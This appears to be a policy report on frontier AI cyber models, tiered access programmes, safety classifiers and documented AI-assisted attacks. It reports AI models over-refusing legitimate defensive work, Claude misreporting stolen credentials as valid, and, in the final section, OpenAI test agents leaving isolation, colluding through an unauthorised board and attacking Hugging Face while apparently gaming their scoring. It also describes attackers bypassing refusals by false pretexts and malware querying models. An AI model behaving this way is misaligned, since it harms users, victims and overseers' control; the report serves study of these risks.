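OpenAI's specialist model GPT-6 Cyber goes further than Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes it as a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security work and offers through both the API and Codex. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it completed 95% of the tasks on one test of remote exploits, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all. The gap was much smaller on a test of breaking into web applications,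 where GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3% and Astra with Daybreak Blue scored 32%. As with GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialist model may differ from what outsiders can use mostly in which requests it accepts, and to a lesser extent in skill.

Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September as its new leading model. This is weaker evidence of a shared safety policy, because companies also limit access to new models when they are short of computing power or want to try them on a few customers first.

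### How two versions differ from a closed API

Anthropic and OpenAI ended up with a widely available version that refuses dangerous cyber work and a restricted-access version that does it. The table compares this design with closing the API and with withholding the model entirely, as Anthropic did in April.

| | Closing the API | Withholding the model | Releasing two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programmer | Uses the model in a chat app or coding agent | Cannot use it | Uses the broad version on any channel |
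| Approved defender | Cannot automate through the API | Uses the full model, including through the API | Uses the restricted version, including through the API |
| Attacker with an ordinary subscription | Can use the model by hand or in a coding agent | Has no access | Can use the broad version, which refuses |
| Main weakness | One session may be enough | The public loses all the model's other uses | Someone may get round the refusals |

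Releasing a public version with safeguards alongside a restricted version deprives the public of much less than withholding the model does. A programmer moving a large company's code to a new system can use nearly all of Fable 5's abilities. But the public version has all of the restricted version's underlying ability, and only the safeguards keep an attacker from using it. In April, an attacker would have had to break into Anthropic or one of its partners to get that ability.

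A developer can also adjust the boundary between the versions without training a new model. Anthropic expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Fable 5, which is more cyber-capable. According to SecurityWeek, users could search source code for flaws with Opus 5, but Anthropic still blocked penetration testing and exploit writing.

Anthropic has since added a way to use Mythos without prompting it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product can have Mythos 5 scan their code, but they cannot ask it to write an exploit. They receive only a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and a person must approve each repair. An attacker who had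 stolen a company's code might still find a list of its flaws useful.

### From chosen partners to applicants

By the end of 2026, most people who could use a Mythos model were no longer "chosen partners". In June an Anthropic manager told Axios that there was no clear timeline for wider access. On 6 October the company opened Mythos to applicants through an expanded Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing members into the program's highest tier.

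Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, as they stood in early December:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply, even on an ordinary paid subscription, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised break-in tests and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 approved users each by default.
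- **Specialized Access** is for testing the most critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government.

All three tiers include the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but their safeguards differ, so Mythos may still refuse to write an exploit for a researcher with Defense Access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Mythos 5.2 and the public Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April.

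Anthropic's approach is close to OpenAI's Daybreak programme, but Anthropic gives individuals its newest restricted model with some safeguards loosened, while Daybreak Blue did not yet offer Astra to individuals on those terms. Strict access limits now apply mainly to the most dangerous work, for which both companies still choose a small number of organisations.

### Who chooses the defenders

A company that receives a powerful security tool before its rivals gains a commercial advantage as well as protection. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now compete on access to models too. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were in Glasswing from the start, while a smaller firm selling similar services could use only models that anyone could buy.

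Anthropic's defence is that it chose partners by how much harm an attack on them could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. That is a good reason to start with the makers of operating systems, whose repairs also protect customers outside Glasswing. The chosen partners still have an advantage, although Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and launched a $35 million fund of credits for such work in August.

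The developers also compete in this market. Anthropic sells Claude Security and decides which other companies may build Mythos into their products. In early December it was not yet accepting applications for security products that let customers prompt the model themselves. This rule has a sound safety reason, but rivals have to trust that safety is the only reason for it.

A private company's judgement about who deserves protection is hard to challenge. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body from the public and private sectors might eventually be better placed to run such projects, and it now publishes what evidence applicants need. It has also involved the US government, which makes the choice less private but creates a problem for organisations outside the US. When Mythos 5 returned in June, some American organisations got it first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access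 for its international partners. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### The partners' own security

Each new partner is another place from which someone could steal access. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has an independent 1% chance per year of having working credentials stolen. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after June, it is about 87%. A programme that starts small for safety therefore becomes less safe as it grows, unless its members' security also improves.

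Anthropic has tightened its requirements accordingly. Organisations in the two higher tiers must have phishing-resistant logins, background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. They must also turn off API keys, and Anthropic recommends a system that authenticates programs without them. It planned to end the use of long-lived keys for Defense Access on 15 December. If an organisation in a higher tier exceeds its approved number of users, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under the limit.

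Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have these controls, so it relies partly on their honesty and competence. But someone who steals a partner's credentials still has to send requests to Anthropic's servers, where the company can see unusual activity and cut off access. It could do neither if the thief had stolen the model's weights instead.

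## The case that access limits stop little and slow defenders

A developer can monitor customers or cut them off only while they use its servers. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can run it without those servers. Sceptics argue that attackers will use whatever model is available, while defenders, who mostly follow the rules, have to deal with refusals and application forms. Some add that developers have commercial reasons for restricting access.

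The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes all of these arguments except the commercial one. He thinks attackers are unlikely to depend on closed models, where dedicated teams monitor and block them. They can instead remove the safety training from an open-weight model, which he estimates is only a few months behind. He expects defenders to gain more than attackers from wide access because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe also wants monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, which puts him close to the supporters of monitored access, but he would make the models widely available from the start.

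### How good a substitute has to be

Suppose a provider shuts out 100 equally harmful attackers, and 90 of them switch to a model that lets them do half as much damage. They still do 45% of the original harm, so the restriction prevents 55%. If the substitute lets them do 95% as much damage, the restriction prevents only 14.5%. (These figures are invented.) The argument that access limits stop little therefore depends on how many attackers switch and how much capability they lose by switching. Researchers can measure that loss by testing both models on the same tasks. Counting the attackers who switch is harder because they don't disclose which model they moved to.

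In June 2026, more than 40 security leaders signed a letter against the government order that had taken Fable 5 offline. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led the group. According to the letter, people could get the ability that had alarmed officials from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, or Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7. The signatories were objecting to a government ban, but their reasoning also applies to delaying API access.

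Stamos also told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. If so, attackers had good substitutes for Fable 5 in June but not for Mythos, the model Anthropic was restricting most.

However, another developer already had a model with similar capabilities. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites tests that AISI published on 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, in which the other developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos scored 68.6%. The paper concedes that restrictions still delay attackers, and its own results support this. Its system scored nine out of nine with assistance but zero out of nine autonomously, and the assistance took months of expert design that an ordinary attacker could not easily reproduce.

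The most widely cited evidence for substitution is *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Stanislav Fort, who works for AISLE, a company with its own system for finding software flaws. Fort isolated the code behind flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. They did much worse on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. One recovered the full chain of reasoning, while another classified the code as secure.

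Fort chose which code to show the models, whereas a real attacker has to find the few suspicious lines in a large program. When he later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, only one recognised in every run that the flaw was gone. The models also suggested ways to exploit the original flaw, but nobody tested whether these worked. Fort acknowledges that his experiments do not show an open model carrying out the whole process. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, which reviews the sceptics' arguments, compares finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and building an exploit to making a lockpick that uses it.

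Running a substitute model also costs money. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that most people only have the hardware for small open-weight models, which are usually weaker than the leading closed ones. But an attacker can rent computing power, and larger open models can be cheap. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites evaluations in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, performed well against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on security tasks at half the cost. It also cites a joint British and American government evaluation that found Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, well below the newest closed models in cyber capability. For an attacker with some money, the main drawback of switching is probably the substitute's weaker capability rather than its cost.

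An attacker who takes over someone else's account doesn't need a substitute model. In SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026), Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, calls identity checks reasonable but says they fail against an AI agent that is already inside a network with valid credentials. But a stolen account is less dependable for the attacker than a downloaded model, because the provider can close the account.

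Evidence about what attackers do after losing access is thin. *The safety penalty*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, says that after developers banned state-sponsored hackers, the hackers moved to models on their own machines. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris writes that adversaries carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models while Fable 5 was offline. Both claims are plausible, but neither article gives figures.

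### The proposal to teach AI agents to hack

If attackers will get capable models anyway, defenders need protection other than access limits. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (4 February 2026), Zhuo, Ding and colleagues propose that defenders build attacking agents themselves. The paper is a policy argument and reports no new experiment.

The paper starts from the same economics of volume as Carlini and colleagues, then reviews developers' protections, including filtering training data, training models to refuse and filtering their output. It argues that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". Nobody can restrict access to open-weight models. A restricted model can also leak, or someone else can build an equivalent, and a small amount of further training can then undo the model's refusals.

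Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need to know how attacks will unfold, which they cannot learn from a list of possible flaws. They want better tests first, because existing ones leave out important steps, such as combining several exploits. They also want developers to train agents for security work, instead of having general models follow a procedure that experts wrote. The agents would train in cyber ranges like the one OpenAI uses for testing, where a program can check whether an attack succeeded.

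To keep these agents from causing harm, the researchers would grade each version by its measured ability and use the grade to decide where it may run. The offensive agents would stay in isolated, audited ranges that record everything they do. Developers would use those records to train separate defensive agents that can only detect and repair flaws, then release them to the public.

This plan restricts access too. If a restricted model can leak, so can an agent trained to hack, and that leak might do more damage. Zhuo and colleagues admit that it would be hard to limit such agents to responsible researchers, and they suggest access control as one solution. Their paper is therefore better evidence against relying on access limits alone than against having them. The objection also applies only once capable models have spread, so restrictions may still be useful before then.

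They consider the possibility that few criminals will adopt AI agents, since break-ins require stealth and reliability, but reply that early phishing kits were also unreliable and still profitable at scale. Their own table of test results may have understated the danger. It lists 12.5% as the best performance on CVE-Bench. A day later, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, though on its own selection of the challenges.

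OpenAI, with GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic, with Claude Security, have since done something similar to what the paper proposes. Both companies rely on access limits to keep these arrangements safe.

### Blocked defensive work

The best-documented case of safeguards obstructing defenders comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of its network. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the response team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions using leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models the team tried as Claude Opus and Fable.

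Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Cisco Talos says the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face does not say by how much. Few organisations could have switched as easily as Hugging Face, which works with open-weight models every day.

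OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the case therefore does not show that ordinary API access caused the attack, or that publishing a model's weights would have prevented it. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and recommended that defenders have a suitable model of their own ready before an emergency.

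*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models refuse defenders. It uses 2,390 requests that students made while defending live networks in an American college competition, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them overall, but 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for system hardening (making a machine harder to attack). When students said they were authorised, the models refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% when they didn't. A follow-up test on the same tasks suggested that the statement itself made refusals more likely.

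These figures may not describe current systems, because the researchers tested three models from 2024. They also counted vague answers as refusals. The one open-weight model still refused 6.6% of requests, so switching to an open model does not always remove the problem. The researchers also describe a risk that applies especially to APIs. A person who gets a refusal can explain the request or do the job by hand, but an unattended program may fail, or report that it has secured a machine when it has not.

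More recent cases suggest that the problem has continued:

- The security researcher Graham Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code about new settings in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. Anthropic's filter blocked the question.
- Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team told TechCrunch, in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), that Fable rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post.
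- *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that part of an authorised testing project began refusing work it had done a week earlier. The project's code had not changed, but the provider's safety classifier had.
- *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security operations in two or three of five runs. That is a very small sample, in a paper that argues for specialised models.

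How much access limits hinder security work depends on the task. According to Blasting News' *IA e cybersecurity* (2026), Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense prefers to run open models on his own machines because restrictions on cloud models would hamper his offensive research. Giuseppe Cali, another researcher, is unaffected because he uses AI only for the first stage of working out how a program functions. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, company engineer Jeff Crume treats safeguards that may slow performance as part of the job.

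Nearly all these complaints are about filters and refusals, which affect people who already have access. They are not direct evidence about API gating, which stops defenders from automating work with a model even if the model would have answered every request.

Vetting can reduce the number of refusals. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* says that nobody needs to apply to review code and repair known flaws with its generally available models. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, by the technology services company WWT, says that some applicants to Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes report approval within a business day. In July, before Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants, Moussouris objected that most organisations would never qualify for it.

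Approval also has to work in practice. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that users filed more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about blocks on apparently harmless material. One was that Claude did not recognise customers' approved exemptions through the API. Cisco Talos advises security teams to track their refusal rates. Providers could track these rates for verified customers and publish them with approval times, so that outsiders could see whether vetting was solving the problem.

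Even so, a refusal delays a repair only if the repair was waiting for someone to find or understand the flaw. According to Aspen Digital, Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May, and they had fixed only 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. More access to models that find flaws would not have helped them much, though a model that writes reliable repairs might have.

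The arguments about substitution and friction also conflict. If open-weight models are good enough for attackers, defenders can use them too, as Hugging Face did. The sceptics' best answer is that attackers have time to set up a new model, whereas a hospital under attack does not. Cisco Talos notes that buying the hardware to run a model privately can take months and that most security teams lack the specialists to do it. These obstacles are a good reason to expect restrictions to burden small defenders more than organised attackers, but they also make switching hard for attackers with few resources.

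### Commercial explanations

Closing an API while keeping one's own products open can be good for business. Customers who want the newest model have to use the developer's coding agent, and a developer short of computing capacity has fewer requests to serve. Rivals also have a harder time collecting the many answers they would need for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The idea that developers restrict API access for these reasons is an interpretation, and the evidence for it is mixed.

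The delay of GPT-5.3-Codex favoured OpenAI's own coding agent but did not affect GitHub's competing product. The delay of GPT-5.5 lasted only a day. Anthropic planned to limit subscribers' use of Fable 5 rather than API customers' use.

Anthropic gave computing capacity as the reason for those limits on subscribers. *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts* relays a Financial Times report that a shortage of computing power also delayed Mythos's wider release. A shortage could explain why a company admits few customers, but not why it trains a model to refuse to write exploits.

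Fable 5's classifiers screen for attempts at copying, which is direct evidence that Anthropic worries about it. Moussouris says that Chinese developers have improved their models partly by distilling American ones. However, OpenAI did not mention copying as a reason when it explained its API delays in 2026.

Andrew Ng, an AI educator and a prominent advocate of open models, thinks that a meaningful part of AI safety work now aims at regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), he says that developers of closed models are lobbying harder against open-weight competitors because those competitors have almost caught up. He cites the timing as support, but the developers could also be lobbying because they think more capable open models are more dangerous. Moussouris suggests another motive. She thinks American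 developers adopt oversensitive filters so that the government does not single them out for export controls.

A restriction can work whatever the motive for it. If a company delays its API to sell more subscriptions, attackers still have to do without the API in the meantime. The motive matters more for predicting what the company will do when safety and profit conflict. Outsiders could look for signs of the motive by checking whether a developer also delays API access to models with little cyber capability, and whether it opens the API once the promised safeguards are ready.

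## What recorded attacks show about automation and channel

The case for restricting the API before other channels depends on attackers automating their work through the API. Some do, but the attackers in the best-known case automated a coding agent, and others have used stolen API keys or models from developers who restrict very little. Many published accounts leave out the channel, the number of victims or how much of the work the model did.

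### The espionage campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the product to spy. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group, which Anthropic named GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

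Anthropic wrote the harness for Claude Code, which is its own product. The attackers put a second harness around it, a framework of their own that ran many copies of the agent at once, assigned them tasks, tracked each attack's progress and collected the results. Anthropic does not say whether the attackers signed in with subscriptions or API keys. If they used subscriptions, they could have continued even if Anthropic had closed its API.

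People chose the targets, approved the move from studying a target to attacking it and the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. On the web page that accompanies the report, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". If all 30 targets had gone through every stage, that would be 120 to 180 decisions, but most of the attacks presumably failed earlier.

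Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent 1–4 hours finding and using a way into a target, while the operator spent 2–10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2–6 hours extracting and sorting data, and the operator spent 5–20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share in these examples was only about 3–5%, so the percentage depends a lot on how work is measured.

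According to Anthropic's page on the case, the attackers made thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, "often multiple per second". Many reports instead give the figure as thousands of requests per second, an error that came from the original version of the page and that Anthropic corrected on 14 November 2025, a day after publication.

The correction matters for rate limits. A thousand requests per second is 60,000 a minute, more than four times the highest limit Anthropic now publishes for Claude Opus 5.5. Five per second is 300 a minute, far below the lowest of those limits, 4,000. No human hacker could keep up that pace, but many ordinary API customers could exceed it, so a limit designed for normal business use would not have stopped the campaign.

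Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They may have done much of this checking outside Claude, where Anthropic could not see it. If so, the 80–90% figure overstates the model's share of the work.

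Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the attackers lied about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic eventually detected them because their activity was sustained. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned the organisations affected and brought in the authorities. By then the attackers had stolen data, and Anthropic saw signs that they had passed their access to other teams.

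### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Ars Technica quoted several sceptical researchers soon after the report came out. Dan Tentler, of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Anthropic largely agrees with Beaumont, having found that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools and put their own effort into connecting those tools to the model.

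Outsiders also had no way to check the report, because it names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as network addresses) that other companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic says it based the 80–90% figure on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but does not show the calculation. Anthropic also sells AI for defence, and its report ends by recommending that security teams use AI, although few companies would choose to promote a product by disclosing that spies had used it.

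The basic claim has become easier to believe since then, because outsiders have found similar campaigns without Anthropic's help. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) describes one that researchers at the security company Hunt.io discovered in June 2026, when they found an attacker's unprotected server. It held 2,431 files, including victims' source code and the operators' logs. Chinese attackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's model, to automate attacks that breached government systems and targeted financial firms. The case shows attackers using Claude Code to automate espionage, but it does not confirm Anthropic's figures for GTG-1002, which was a different campaign.

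### Two criminal campaigns with less autonomy

A month before Anthropic detected GTG-1002, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it. By Anthropic's count, the operation affected at least 17 organisations. The criminal directed the work much more closely than GTG-1002 did, and still reached a similar number of organisations. A person closely directing a coding agent can evidently carry out an attack of this size.

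A much larger campaign needed even less autonomy from the model. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 firewalls, about 15 a day, in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Some organisations owned several of the firewalls, so there were fewer victims than devices. The attackers probably wanted money. Amazon's investigators found the attackers because they had left their plans, tools and victims' details on a publicly accessible server.

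The attackers used models from at least two commercial providers. Amazon does not name the providers, say which channel the attackers used or estimate the models' share of the work. The models planned attacks and wrote tools that searched for firewalls with weak passwords. Because ordinary software did the repetitive part, the attackers did not need a new request to a model for each firewall, and they might have managed with a chat app instead of an API.

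Amazon thinks AI gave the attackers efficiency and scale rather than deeper technical skill. They mostly failed against anything beyond the simplest targets, could not repair an attack that went wrong, and moved on to other targets when they met good defences. But Amazon also says that so many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. The models therefore did supply some skill that the attackers lacked, though it was more the skill of a competent programmer than that of an expert hacker.

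### Malware that queries a model while it runs

Malware that uses a model while it runs on a victim's computer needs a channel that works without a person typing, usually an API. Such attacks therefore fit the argument for restricting API access better than the other recorded attacks do, although they have been modest so far.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the first malware that Google's investigators saw querying an AI model in a live operation. In June 2025 they found APT28, a Russian government-backed group, using a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program queried a model for commands to collect documents and system information, ran those commands and sent the results to the attackers. Google does not give the number of victims. An experienced programmer could have written the commands in advance, so it is unclear how much the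 attackers gained from the model.

PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen credentials. The model's developer could not have stopped this by closing its own API. Hugging Face could have cut off access, but the attackers could then have run the same model elsewhere.

Other malware has used Google's own API for its Gemini models:

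- **PROMPTFLUX** queried Gemini for new versions of its own code, to avoid antivirus software. Google found it in June 2025, when it was still experimental and could not break into anything.
- **HONESTCUE**, which Google reported in early 2026, was also experimental. It used Gemini to generate code for downloading and running more malware.
- **PROMPTSPY** runs on Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and the model returns the next tap or swipe. Its operators can replace an API key that Google has disabled, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May.

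Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. Delaying the API release of Google's newest model would not have affected either, because PROMPTFLUX used Gemini 1.5 Flash and PROMPTSPY used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both small, cheap models. To keep such malware off its API, a provider has to monitor how customers use every model it sells.

Google's May report also covers attackers who use models to prepare attacks. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits, work that Google says would have been impractical without AI. Another group of criminals had a zero-day exploit. Google is highly confident that they developed it with an AI model, though it doubts that they used Gemini. They planned to use it against many victims, and Google thinks discovery of the exploit may have prevented that. The model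 probably added to these criminals' skill, and a limit on request volume would not have stopped them from reusing the finished exploit.

### Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed account by any provider. It includes indicators of compromise, which the GTG-1002 report does not. The table shows its main cyber cases.

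| Group | Targets | Known successes | How the work was divided | Access to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations | Mail from at least 8 organisations, and other thefts | AI ran most stages; a person made each targeting decision | Claude Code for at least some of the work |
| GTG-50014, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | No total given | Several companies, and about 200 customers of one of them | AI agents did nearly all the work in one large theft | Partly API keys stolen from victims |
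| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations | At least 3 | Agents searched for flaws unattended; people took part in the break-ins | Not stated |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days, and others | No total given | A person set the targets; agents tested them | Own access, then stolen API keys |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations | At least 14 | One person managed a group of agents | Stolen API keys |

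The hacktivist who attacked European political parties and the media ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim paid for the computing, and the requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic says the thieves took all of these keys from customers and never broke into Anthropic's own systems.

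Attackers can also buy stolen keys and session tokens through brokers. Google found that some underground services that claim to run their own models rely on commercial APIs, so their users never deal with the provider. This is a problem for the argument that providers should open the API to identified users, because a provider may correctly identify a company and still serve someone using that company's stolen credentials.

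The report supports the idea that AI has given attackers skill as well as scale more strongly than Amazon's report did seven months earlier. Two of the GTG-10007 operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university, and one of them had been an intern at a security company. Their agents kept looking for new flaws in security products while the operators were away. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group built working exploits for several families of network equipment. Anthropic believes that AI has closed much of the gap between state-sponsored groups and individuals.

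The two companies were looking at different attackers, which may explain the difference. The models may also have improved. But Anthropic adds that none of the operations depended on a technique that defenders had never seen. The attackers mostly used stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws, as earlier attackers did, but worked faster and against more victims.

Anthropic describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes" and warns against treating the most automated attacks as the most harmful. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the worst break-ins, so a provider that looked only for high volume would miss some of the most damaging attacks. Automation does make attacks cheaper, and Anthropic expects it to make more small targets worth attacking, as the example of the 10,000 small businesses suggests.

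Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because Fable 5 was on general release for only about two months of the period and Mythos was available only to vetted users. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which anyone could buy access to. Restricting access to Mythos therefore did not prevent these attacks, though it may have prevented worse ones.

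### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

By the autumn of 2026, attackers could download a framework instead of having to build their own, as GTG-1002 did. Several open-source frameworks, written for authorized security testing, now connect a model to the tools it needs and run it through the stages of an intrusion.

One attacker combined DeepSeek with a general-purpose agent framework called Hermes Agent. CybersecAsia reports more than 460 targets and at least three breached organisations, a success rate of under 1%. The operation was discovered because the AI system mistakenly exposed its own working files. CybersecAsia says the system worked with little or no human intervention. But according to Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual exploitation, so the agent seems to have been more useful for searching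 than for breaking in.

The FBI warned on 13 November about another framework, ARTEX. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying various attackers had used it since at least August against financial, government and technology organisations, among others. The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) quotes a second post, in which the FBI says ARTEX can take an attacker from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Attackers used it in October to compromise the software company ConnectWise, then tried to log in to the systems of more than 2,250 downstream customers. The FBI does not say in these posts how many logins worked or which models the attackers used.

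Three days after the FBI's warning, Google Threat Intelligence Group's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Google's investigators had found an unprotected server with a framework called exploit_agent. The framework uses several models to study software updates, identify the flaws they repair, and write and launch exploits. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), this was the first time Google's team had seen attackers fully automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws.

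Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished the less autonomous activity it had observed from attacks that are autonomous at every stage. Evidence from the server showed an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, but the coverage gives no number of victims.

Google also described a criminal who planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. ITPro reports that he used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for its agents, and ran the attack from another organisation's cloud servers. He apparently built the system with a coding product and then automated the rest, as in the firewall campaign but much faster.

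The AI agents used in these attacks are not very stealthy. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked several campaigns for Unit 42 and found that the agents used standard tools and left distinct traces. Google's investigators also found that the agent frameworks give up stealth for speed, though the investigators expect this to change.

Defenders do not always benefit in time. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that of the first five AI-agent attacks Switzerland confirmed, four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. This 80% success rate is far higher than the DeepSeek attacker's, most likely because organisations investigate and report attacks that get in but may not notice those that fail.

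### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's own agents, rather than an attacker in the usual sense, carried out one of the largest automated attacks of 2026, the July intrusion at Hugging Face. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, and the agents were supposed to stay isolated. A report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to work out how the test would score them.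 OpenAI said they reached Hugging Face's systems using exposed credentials and software flaws.

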